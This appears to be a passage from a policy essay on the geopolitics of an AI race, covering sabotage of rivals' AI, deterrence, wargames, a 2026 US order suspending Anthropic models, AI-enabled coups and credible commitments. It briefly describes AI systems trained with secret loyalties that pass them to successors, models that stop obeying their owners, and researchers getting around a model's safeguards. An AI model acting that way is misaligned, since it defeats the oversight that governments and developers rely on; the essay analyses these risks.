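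A war over Taiwan would also be a very damaging way for China to slow down a rival's AI, because it could bring in the United States and its allies and China would lose imports that its own industry needs. China has wanted control of Taiwan since long before AI chips mattered, so a fear of falling behind in AI would more likely affect the timing of an attack than be the whole reason for it. Mueller also considers a war over Taiwan that begins for other reasons, during which one side attacks the other's AI sector to weaken it or force concessions. In such a war, the restraint that both sides had shown in peacetime might not last.

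### What people did in exercises

No state has yet faced a rival with AGI, so researchers ask people to act out the decision. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They discuss a crisis, hear options from their staffs and recommend what the president should do. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of such simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners.

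*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within twelve months. They then heard that a leading American company had passed a performance threshold it claimed was AGI and wanted direct help from the government.

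The participants had to decide whether to believe either claim. They often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

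Burdette and Demelash argue that beliefs about the size and durability of an AI advantage drive the temptation to attack. Participants in a RAND exercise had the same briefing but disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. A real president might get equally conflicting advice. Girven of RAND presents its other scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, as practice for decisions that governments have not yet had to make.

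Players went further in another game, Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes turned to military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers said this concern had been growing. The companies in the game tended to stress safety to governments but neglect it internally.

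Exercises like these can show which facts people ask for, which options they think of and how they misread each other, but not how likely an attack is. The designers decide what AI can do and when the crisis comes, and the players face no real losses if their plan goes wrong. The samples are also small. If six groups played a game and none chose to attack, the true rate among such groups could still be as high as 39 percent. And people who play Chinese leaders may be acting out what Americans or Britons expect of China.

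### Making an attack less attractive

Most rivalries do not end in war. Mueller sees no reason why deterrence should be less effective against attacks on AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. He describes three ways a state can discourage such an attack.

One option for the leading state is to protect its AI so that an attack would probably fail. It can conceal or harden its facilities, defend them actively, spread them among several sites or allied countries, and prepare to rebuild. These measures do not depend on anyone believing a threat, but the state has to pay for them before it knows whether it will need them, and some would slow its research. A determined attacker will also look for whatever remains exposed. Mueller extends this approach to include striking a rival's offensive capabilities before the rival can use them, which could start the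 war that the defences were meant to prevent.

Protection does little to deter attacks that the follower would lose little by trying. Suppose a successful attack would be worth 10 to the follower and has a 20 percent chance of success, so an attempt is worth 2 on average. Better defences might cut the chance to 5 percent and the average value to 0.5. That would deter the follower from a missile strike if it would lose 1 by launching it, but not from a cyberattack if it would lose only 0.1.

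Threatening retaliation could deter the cyberattack. If the leader would inflict a loss of 4 in return, the follower should hold back once it sees more than a 10 percent chance that the leader will identify it and respond. The threat is most credible for a large attack, because nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously and the attacker would have to consider the victim's nuclear weapons. Small or deniable attacks are harder to deter, so Mueller considers the ability to trace attacks valuable under any strategy. Threatening to reply in kind may not be enough, because a follower that is losing the race might willingly give up some of its own AI to cripple the leader's.

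Explicit red lines make a threat more credible, but the rival also learns from them how far it can safely go. Hendrycks and his co-authors advise building data centres away from cities, which would save lives if deterrence failed. A state could instead build them near cities to suggest that any strike would escalate. That might make deterrence less likely to fail, but it would use civilians as a shield.

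The remaining approach is to make peace more attractive by reassuring the rival. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders thought the alternative was slow strangulation, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same way if they were about to lose the race decisively. The United States could offer joint research, more openness about its plans or a share of the benefits. It could even leave some of its AI deliberately open to attack, although this would be hard to arrange because its industry is so large and so widely spread among private companies. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals trust actions more than words. Benefits work best when they continue only while both sides behave well.

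These approaches can conflict. A state cannot both harden its data centres and leave them vulnerable as reassurance, and information it shares to calm a rival may also help that rival choose targets. Mueller suggests starting with measures that have few such drawbacks: reducing obvious weaknesses, talking to China about shared risks, and not exaggerating what AGI will do for the military. The last would cost nothing, but companies trying to attract investors have more influence over expectations than the American government does.

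*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops the protective approach into a full strategy. In nuclear planning, a force that can "ride out" an attack can still respond afterward, so its owner does not have to fire in a hurry. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry similarly resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy is meant to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

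Mazarr proposes a similar strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. He adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Both strategies suit a gradual transition better than a sudden jump in capability, which would leave a state much less time to repair damage and counter new weapons.

Resilience could also alarm a follower. If sabotage is its last means of restraining the leader, each data centre the leader moves underground weakens that means, and the follower may decide to use it while it still can. The leader could reduce this risk by building in protection from the start, before the follower comes to depend on the threat of sabotage. The follower can also make itself more resilient. If it is confident that its government, power grid and nuclear forces would survive whatever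 the leader's AI could do to them, it has less need to stop that AI from being built.

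## What could the leading state do with its advantage?

Suppose the follower neither attacks nor catches up, and the leader ends up with AI that no rival can match. The leader's options would range from selling subscriptions to ending other states' independence.

| Use of the lead | What the leader would need | Who could resist |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access | Better or cheaper AI than anyone else sells | Any buyer with a second supplier |
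| Setting terms for allies | AI that allies rely on and cannot quickly replace | Allies that control part of the supply chain or act together |
| Economic coercion | Control of something the target badly needs, and cooperation from other suppliers | Large economies that can retaliate |
| Disarming rivals | A way to disable their forces and stop them from rebuilding | States with a secure second strike |
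| Lasting domination | The same power over every state, indefinitely | Perhaps only people inside the leading state |

The leading state could start by selling AI and later use it to pressure the buyers. If a country buys cheap AI and rebuilds its hospitals and tax offices around it, the seller may some years later set conditions for continued access.

### Selling access and setting terms

American AI companies already sell to most of the world, so the US government gains influence only if it can shape those sales. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the Trump administration to treat its AI exports programme as economic statecraft rather than merely approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

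How much the leading state can demand from an ally for access to its AI depends on the ally's next-best option. If the leader's AI adds 10 units to the ally's yearly output and a Chinese open-weight model would add 7, the ally should give up no more than 3 units a year to keep its access. If the leader's AI added 40 and the alternative 15, the ally might give up as much as 25. A state whose lead is only months long may therefore have little leverage over its allies, even if they use its models everywhere, because the alternatives would be nearly as good.

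A sudden cut-off would hurt the ally more than these figures indicate, because switching takes time. Suppose the ally would lose the full 10 in the first year, but only 4 if it had kept a backup system that costs 1 a year. The backup is worth having if the ally thinks the yearly chance of a cut-off is above one in six. Each time the leader uses its power over access, its customers have reason to raise their estimate of that chance.

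Some allies have leverage of their own. Taiwan has its chip factories, South Korea makes most of the advanced memory that AI uses, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The United States can ask a good deal of these countries, but it also needs them, so they have much more to bargain with than a country that only buys AI.

### The order of June 2026

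The US government showed on 12 June 2026 how quickly it could cut off access to AI models. It ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern behind it. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Lawfare described this as the first time export controls had been enforced on access to an AI model.

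The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, the order denied allies a capability they could have obtained from China.

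On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

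The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, although a 2 June executive order disclaimed any such requirement. In August, the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for the strongest models but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026), Conner lists unknowns including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

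The episode is evidence that Washington can control access, not that it has a decisive advantage. It lasted less than three weeks, and customers could still use Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors. Washington also demanded nothing from other countries in return for lifting the order, so nobody learned what they would have conceded.

### How allies and middle powers responded

The order alarmed politicians who disagree on most other issues. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) names Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among those who called for AI sovereignty, meaning national control over the AI a country depends on. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that if others control your infrastructure, they can unplug it. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's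 Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national security.

Much of the sharpest criticism came from candidates and members of parliament, who do not have to fund an alternative. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allied governments' reactions as mixed and reports that within a week more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* notes that many foreign critics did not mention the United States directly.

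The European Union began to act before the order. It depends on outside countries for more than 80 percent of its technology. On 3 June the European Commission proposed a package of laws and investment meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The plan calls for about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission has not decided where the money will come from. Only around 10 percent of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

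Other countries would struggle to catch up even if they had the money. The United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If every other country tripled its capacity while those two stood still, the other countries' combined share would rise from 10 to 25 percent. If the United States and China also tripled theirs, that share would stay at 10 percent.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Delegates had already discussed a coalition of middle powers at a summit in New Delhi in February. Such a group could bargain better than its members separately, but they would have to agree on who hosts the data centres and who can use them in a crisis. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford suggests that Europe build smaller, more efficient models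 and asks whether closing a gap of a few percentage points is worth the cost of racing. Her question is a good one while the gap is small, but it would be much less reassuring if AI began to improve itself and the gap became large.

Other countries are moving closer to the leader. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel belong to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for secure chip supplies and advanced manufacturing, and India joined at the New Delhi summit. Membership may give them a say in American policy, though the June order still applied to Britain. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American restrictions could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals. Smaller countries can use that competition to get better terms from both sides, as long as Chinese models remain good enough to be a real alternative.

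### Coercion, disarmament and domination

Economic coercion often fails. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined 115 cases of economic sanctions between 1914 and 1990 and counted 40 successes. The political scientist Robert Pape rechecked those 40 and judged only five to be successes. These counts may understate how often coercion works, because a state that gives in to a threat never suffers the sanction and so may not appear in the data. They still suggest that a target will bear heavy losses to avoid conceding something it cares about.

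A large economy can also retaliate. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that car makers, chip makers and arms manufacturers need. President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, but within three weeks the two governments had agreed to a truce. A leading state with far better AI might eventually design substitutes for such materials, but China would keep this leverage until that state had built the mines and factories to produce them.

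To disarm a nuclear rival, the leading state would need a way to block its second strike, and there may not be one. It would also have to keep the rival disarmed. The ceasefire that ended the Gulf War in 1991 obliged Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors destroyed a great deal, but they left in 1998 amid disputes over access, and the suspicion that remained led to the invasion of 2003. Policing China in the same way would be a far larger task than policing Iraq, a defeated country of middling size, even with AI to read the satellite images.

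A leader might instead let its rival keep its nuclear weapons but demand that it give up advanced AI. This demand would sound milder and carry less risk of immediate retaliation. But giving up advanced AI would be the kind of power-shifting concession that can lead to war in Powell's model.

An initial victory would not be enough for lasting domination, because dominant states have lost their position when rivals copied their technology, when the costs became too great, or when a new generation of rulers wanted something else. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove some of these causes. An AI system can be copied exactly, does not grow old, and could enforce the same rules for a very long time. The leader would still have to watch every place where someone might build a competing system. If it succeeded, other states would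 have little chance of resisting, and any change would probably have to come from within the leading state or from AI systems that stopped obeying it.

### Would a benign leader make the world more stable?

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep partly because no state would stabilise the world economy by keeping its market open to other countries' goods and lending to them in a panic. In his view, Britain was no longer able to do this and the United States was unwilling. Gilpin and others developed this idea into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open international order needs one dominant state, because smaller states have too little reason to help provide benefits that everyone shares.

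A benign AI leader could share medicines, protect weaker countries from cyberattacks and stop terrorists from using AI to make pathogens. If its lead were so large that rivals had no hope of catching up, they might also stop spending money on a race. Providing such benefits may not require a single leader, though. The political scientist Duncan Snidal showed in 1985 that a small group of large states can have enough reason to provide shared benefits together. He also pointed out that a state strong enough to provide them alone could force others to pay for them.

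In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a version of democratic leadership called "entente", a name he borrowed from RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, slow its adversaries' access to them and use AI to gain "robust military superiority". It would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would do better to stop competing and accept the offer than to fight a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and democracy seemed to have won.

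*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published fifteen months later, pays much more attention to how democracies might misuse their lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises his rule that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people. He finds autonomous weapons and AI that plans strategy harder to judge, because a democracy may need them to defend itself. The Decoder reports that his main worry about these uses is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". He also favours using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", though autocrats would probably not see this as defence.

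A government that starts out benign may not remain so. The Biden administration put the weights of advanced models under export control, and Trump rescinded that rule on returning to office. Less than a year and a half later, his administration imposed the June order. A lead that lasted for decades would pass through many governments. If each had a 10 percent chance of abusing it, the chance that at least one of the next five would do so is about 41 percent.

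Even if the leader's intentions never changed, other states could not verify them, and its power alone would worry rivals. Katzke and Futerman argue that talk of military superiority and an "eternal 1991" gives China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security. American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese plan for permanent superiority, however generous its terms.

Both sides can cite evidence from the period since 1991. No great powers fought each other directly while the United States had no equal. But the political scientist Nuno Monteiro calculated in 2011 that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. He argued that having a single dominant power makes its wars with smaller states more likely, because no other great power can restrain it or protect them.

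In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, even for readers who want American dominance. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, so the coalition could win the race and then lose control of what it had built. Katzke and Futerman add that this danger would be greatest if AI provided the decisive advantage that racers hope for. A system able to overwhelm the world's armies could also overwhelm its owner's, and if its capabilities improved fast enough to outpace every rival, there would be little time to develop ways of controlling it.

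Supporters of the entente can reply that some state may gain the lead whatever anyone recommends, and that a country with elections, courts and a free press is the safest one to have it. That is a good reason to prefer a democratic leader to an autocratic one, but a weaker reason to help anyone gain an overwhelming lead. Other states accepted British and American leadership partly because they could bargain, resist or go elsewhere, and an overwhelming lead would take those options away. The reply also depends on the elections and courts still working once the government had the AI.

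### Power inside the leading state

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could defeat an authoritarian rival but become authoritarian in the process, in which case most of its citizens would gain little from winning. An AI system that gave the country a decisive advantage over others would give the few people who controlled it a similar advantage over other Americans. These people might be the heads of one company, the leader of a government project or part of the national security establishment. A race would make this concentration of power more likely, because a project that must be fast and secret leaves little room for public debate or oversight.

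Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate. The hard-liners who moved against Gorbachev in 1991 had tanks in Moscow, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. The authors identify three ways in which AI could weaken this protection:

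- **Loyal workforces:** A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Nobody would then be in a position to refuse an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalties:** Someone who helped build an AI system could train it to serve him while it appeared to serve the state. If AI systems design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access:** A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use millions of copies to plan a coup, hack its opponents and develop weapons.

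An abrupt lead makes exclusive access more dangerous. If AI research went ten times faster, a company that kept its best model to itself for three months would give its insiders a lead over everyone else worth two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Courts, legislators and journalists would also have less time to understand what the model could do.

The events of June 2026 show how a government could come to decide who has access to AI models, though there is no evidence that the government used that power to entrench itself. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. The center accepts that a government may sometimes need to block a dangerous model, and that the June order may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to require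 public disclosure and court review whenever a president blocks a model. Anthropic likewise said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Even without a coup, a state could also become less dependent on its people. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from taxpayers and often give them less say. If AI did most of the work and machines did most of the fighting, a rich and powerful state might have little practical reason to listen to its citizens. The outcome would depend largely on how strong the country's institutions were when the change began. Norway, for example, was a well-established democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

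Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the best models. Katzke and Futerman similarly want an AI system to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Whoever decides how the system interprets those principles would still have considerable power. And if Congress, the courts and several companies all have the best model, foreign spies have more places to steal it from, so a government that fears losing its lead will be tempted to limit access.

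## Can the leader make promises that others believe?

A follower has less reason to attack the leader if it expects a tolerable future under the leader's power. The leader can promise to respect the follower's independence and give it a share of what AI produces. But the commitment problem applies here too, because the leader will have little reason to keep its word once it is far ahead. The two sides are better placed to agree on such promises while neither knows who will win, because either might turn out to need them.

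### A bargain made before anyone has won

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. It argues that a state would rather have a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources than a 20 percent chance of all of them.

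This is true if each additional gain is worth less than the one before. Suppose the value of a share rises as its square root, so that a share four times as large is worth only twice as much. A guaranteed 20 percent is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20 percent chance of everything is worth 0.20. The state with the better odds also benefits from a guarantee. A guaranteed 80 percent is worth √0.8, or about 0.89, while an 80 percent chance of everything is worth 0.80.

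Many other splits would also suit both sides. A state with a chance *p* of winning should accept any guaranteed share larger than *p*².

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the follower would accept | Most the follower could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 36% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | 10% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

The leader has less reason to be generous as it becomes more certain of winning, and no reason once it has won. The United States already leads by some months, so the best time for this bargain may have passed.

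The square root implies fairly mild risk aversion. The American cost-benefit guidelines that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite assume that people are considerably more reluctant to gamble. But those guidelines are about citizens' money, and governments may feel differently about gambling with power.

### What undoes the bargain

The two states may disagree about their chances of winning. If each thinks it is 80 percent likely to win, each will want at least 64 percent of what is at stake, and no division can give both that much. If they are equally confident, a deal is possible only when each puts its chances at about 71 percent or lower. Mazarr reports that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. China's emphasis on applying AI could make Beijing just as confident.

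A state may also value dominance for its own sake. A government that wants above all to be the strongest will not accept second place, even in a much richer world. Suppose sole control raised the value of having everything from 1 to 1.25 for the leader. An 80 percent chance of sole control would then be worth 1, more than any partial share.

Even if both states want the bargain, the winner can break it. Under the 80–20 split, a victorious leader could raise its payoff from 0.89 to 1 by keeping everything. If the follower won unexpectedly, the bargain would require it to hand over 80 percent, and keeping everything would raise its payoff from 0.45 to 1.

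A more modest promise would be easier to keep. Suppose the loser gets 5 percent, whichever state it is. The follower can then expect 0.2 × √0.95 + 0.8 × √0.05, or about 0.37, which is much better than 0.20. The leader can expect 0.82 instead of 0.80. Either winner would gain only about 0.03 by cheating, but it would still need a reason to keep the promise that outweighs that gain.

Patell and Guest explain why the usual penalties might not make the leading state keep its promises. A president who breaks a public promise normally loses the trust of voters and other governments. But voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and a state that no longer needs other governments can ignore their disapproval. The leading state's intentions could also change because a new government takes office or because overwhelming power changes the existing one.

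Spending a lot of money to demonstrate good intentions would not help much. An aggressive leader would gladly spend as much as a restrained one, because it gains even more from avoiding an attack while it is still vulnerable. A convincing promise needs a penalty that the leader suffers only if it breaks its word, or an arrangement that prevents it from doing so.

Patell and Guest suggest that the leader could create such a cost by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. The leader could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the leader attacked. To enforce the 5 percent promise, the chips would have to be worth more than 5 percent of everything the leader won, so a deposit that looks enormous today might soon be too small. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as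 prized historical artefacts. The leader might also take its deposit back by force, though it would then have to attack two countries at once.

### Institutions that bind the strong

Countries that win major wars face a similar problem, because they suddenly have far more power than the states around them. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) writes that a winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or build an order that they will support. To build such an order, it must convince them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them, and one way is to join institutions that restrict its actions.

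Ikenberry sees the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 as increasingly ambitious attempts to do this. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and the financial institutions planned at Bretton Woods. It gave up some of its freedom to act alone, and in return gained an international order that suited it and might outlast its advantage. Ikenberry compares this order to a constitution, which "limit[s] the returns to power". A party that loses an election can accept the result because it expects to keep its rights and run again.

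He also uses these institutions to explain why Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO. They thought states so closely tied to one another were less likely to exploit Soviet weakness.

A rival can test the leader's restraint by watching how it responds when a vote or ruling goes against it. Ikenberry expects democracies to bind themselves more convincingly than other states, which would make it harder for China to reassure rivals this way if it were the leader.

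The political scientist Randall Schweller praises the book in *The Problem of International Order Revisited* but is sceptical that institutions bind in this way. The United States gave some reason for doubt when it blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in December 2019, the body had too few members to hear new cases.

Ikenberry argues that a large gap in power makes binding agreements easier, because the strong state can give up short-term gains and weaker states are more eager to limit its power. That may hold only while the strong state needs something from the others. In 1945 the United States wanted bases, markets and allies against the Soviet Union. A leader whose AI could supply most of what it wanted would have less reason to accept limits.

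A state can also bind itself through its own laws. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert operations, but such laws are hard to write. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a significant armed conflict, which it defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An AI attack might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours, so it could fall outside that definition.

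### Joint projects and shared ownership

If other countries owned part of the leading AI project, they could influence its decisions before the leader had used its advantage. The United States shared a strategic technology in this way in 1964, when it founded Intelsat with its allies to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States could have built the system alone, but chose partners mainly because it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence in developing countries.

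The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the original rules guaranteed it a majority. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of partners holding another 12.5 percent. To move quickly and control the early choices, it accepted less influence later. It agreed to renegotiate, and from 1973 its share could not exceed 40 percent.

The United States gave up fairly little in that trade because everyone expected its lead in satellites to shrink. A leader that expected its AI advantage to grow would be giving up much more. Intelsat also did little to reassure the main rival, the Soviet Union, which was not a founding member and set up its own smaller system, Intersputnik, in 1971.

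Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI, defining AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, but six of the nine founding countries would have to agree to major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to shutdown switches for the project's data centres. The partners would therefore not have to trust American reports about who was using the model, as long as no complete copy existed elsewhere.

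China would not be a founder, but the founders would encourage it to join. A country that stayed outside but stopped training the most advanced models would receive some equity, cheap but restricted access, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and expects many details to be wrong. The plan is weak as reassurance because China would have to give up its own programme first and depend on other countries' promises afterwards, as the Soviet Union would have done under the Baruch Plan.

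In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting foreign governments and citizens, including rivals, buy shares in the leading companies, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom thinks investors would trust established property law more than an institution invented for AGI, and that wealthy and powerful shareholders everywhere would have a personal reason to defend it.

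Shares may bring money without much control. Bostrom imagines a company in which some shares have one vote and others have 1,000. If 5 percent of the shares had 1,000 votes each, a country that held 20 percent of the company in one-vote shares would receive a fifth of the profits but cast about 0.4 percent of the votes.

Investors can read a company's accounts, but they would have trouble enforcing their rights against the host government. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. Washington could likewise freeze Chinese-held shares in an American AI company, which could give it leverage over Beijing.

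To reduce this risk, Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries and making them depend on regular coded messages from a group of governments. If nine governments held keys and the centres needed messages from at least four, any six could stop the machines by staying silent. He admits that rivals would probably still run their own AI projects, although a stake in the leader's success might make those projects a little less urgent.

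### Sharing benefits and access

The leader can share benefits without sharing control. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that sharing benefits could make a race less dangerous by reducing what states expect to lose if they come second. The square-root example suggests that even a small share could help. If the winner gave up 1 percent, it would lose about 0.005 in utility, while a loser that otherwise had nothing would gain 0.1.

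*Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* divides the possible gifts into money, access to advanced AI, and resources for developing it, such as chips. These gifts differ in how easily the leader can take them back and in what else the follower can do with them.

| What the leader shares | Can it take it back? | How it might arm the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Not once the follower has it | The follower could buy chips or weapons |
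| Access to a model | Yes, almost at once | The follower could copy some abilities through distillation |
| Chips | Only with difficulty | The follower could train models of its own |
| A model's weights | No | The follower could remove the safeguards and pass on copies |

The follower can easily check whether it has received any of these, but not whether they will keep coming. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes binding commitments to share benefits as probably infeasible for technical reasons and predicts that states will rely on softer ones. The American order of June 2026 showed how quickly access can end.

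Gifts that the leader cannot withdraw would reassure the follower most, but they are also the most dangerous to give. A follower that had the leader's model weights would no longer depend on the leader's goodwill, and might use the model to attack the leader. Each extra copy also makes it easier for terrorists or criminals to obtain the model. The leader could avoid most of these dangers by sharing the products of AI, such as medicines, instead of the model itself, but the follower would then remain dependent.

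GovAI suggests sharing defensive tools, including AI that protects computer networks or detects new pandemics. These tools could make the follower safer without greatly increasing its power to attack. Cybersecurity is a difficult case, because a system that finds flaws in the follower's software so engineers can fix them may find the same flaws in the leader's.

### Leaving the rival's nuclear deterrent intact

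A follower that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons does not have to rely entirely on the leader's promises, because it can punish an attempt at conquest. The leader could preserve this ability by not building extensive missile defences or systems for tracking the follower's submarines and mobile launchers.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their missile defences very small, so that each would remain vulnerable to retaliation. Each could use satellites to check that the other was not building large defences. A promise not to locate submarines would be much harder to check, because improvements in data analysis are hard to see from outside.

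The leader would give up protection its citizens might reasonably want, including against an accidental launch or an attack by a smaller nuclear state. The United States left the treaty in 2002, saying it needed defences against such states, and in 2025 President Trump announced plans for Golden Dome, a missile shield for the whole country. Preserving deterrence would also do nothing for countries without nuclear weapons, and it would not stop the leader from outgrowing a nuclear rival or pressuring that rival on smaller matters.

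### AI systems built to keep commitments

AI might make promises easier to enforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could help states monitor treaties and bind themselves to agreements they would like to make but cannot credibly promise to keep today. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their models to behave. If every powerful American model reliably refused to help conquer another country, the United States could not use those models for conquest, whoever was president.

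No developer can yet guarantee that a model will always refuse to design weapons, since users keep finding ways around models' safeguards. A rival would also need to know that no unrestricted model was running in a secret data centre, and that nobody had retrained the restricted model to remove the restriction, which anyone with the weights can do cheaply. Even a model that always refused might invent a material that engineers could use in a weapon.

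The restriction would also have to carry over to the next generation of AI. A model could refuse to help build any successor that lacks it, but Patell and Guest warn that this would make AI harder to correct if it had the wrong goals. A government could also use this method to make a bad set of principles permanent.

Simpler machines might be easier to trust. In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can be used only for defence. A drone that stops working outside its owner's territory only has to detect its location. That is a simpler task than determining who started the war, which a weapon that fires only after an enemy attack would have to do. Rivals would still need to know that the leader had no large force of ordinary weapons.

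Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties, such as a switch that cuts power to a state's military data centres if sensors detect that it has launched a first strike. They compare this with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used that procedure in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result. An automatic switch would not depend on other governments' cooperation, but an enemy that could fake evidence of a first strike could shut down the leader's defences.

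These devices could also make threats more credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the power to make firm commitments can enable extortion and brinkmanship. A leader that could build a system to keep a promise automatically could also build one to attack a neighbour unless that neighbour surrendered territory, and make the attack impossible to call off.

### How much reassurance is enough?

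A promise can prevent an attack without removing all doubt. Suppose the follower would lose 100 if it lost its independence and 30 if it attacked first, and the attack would certainly succeed. It should then attack only if it thinks the chance of otherwise losing its independence is above 30 percent.

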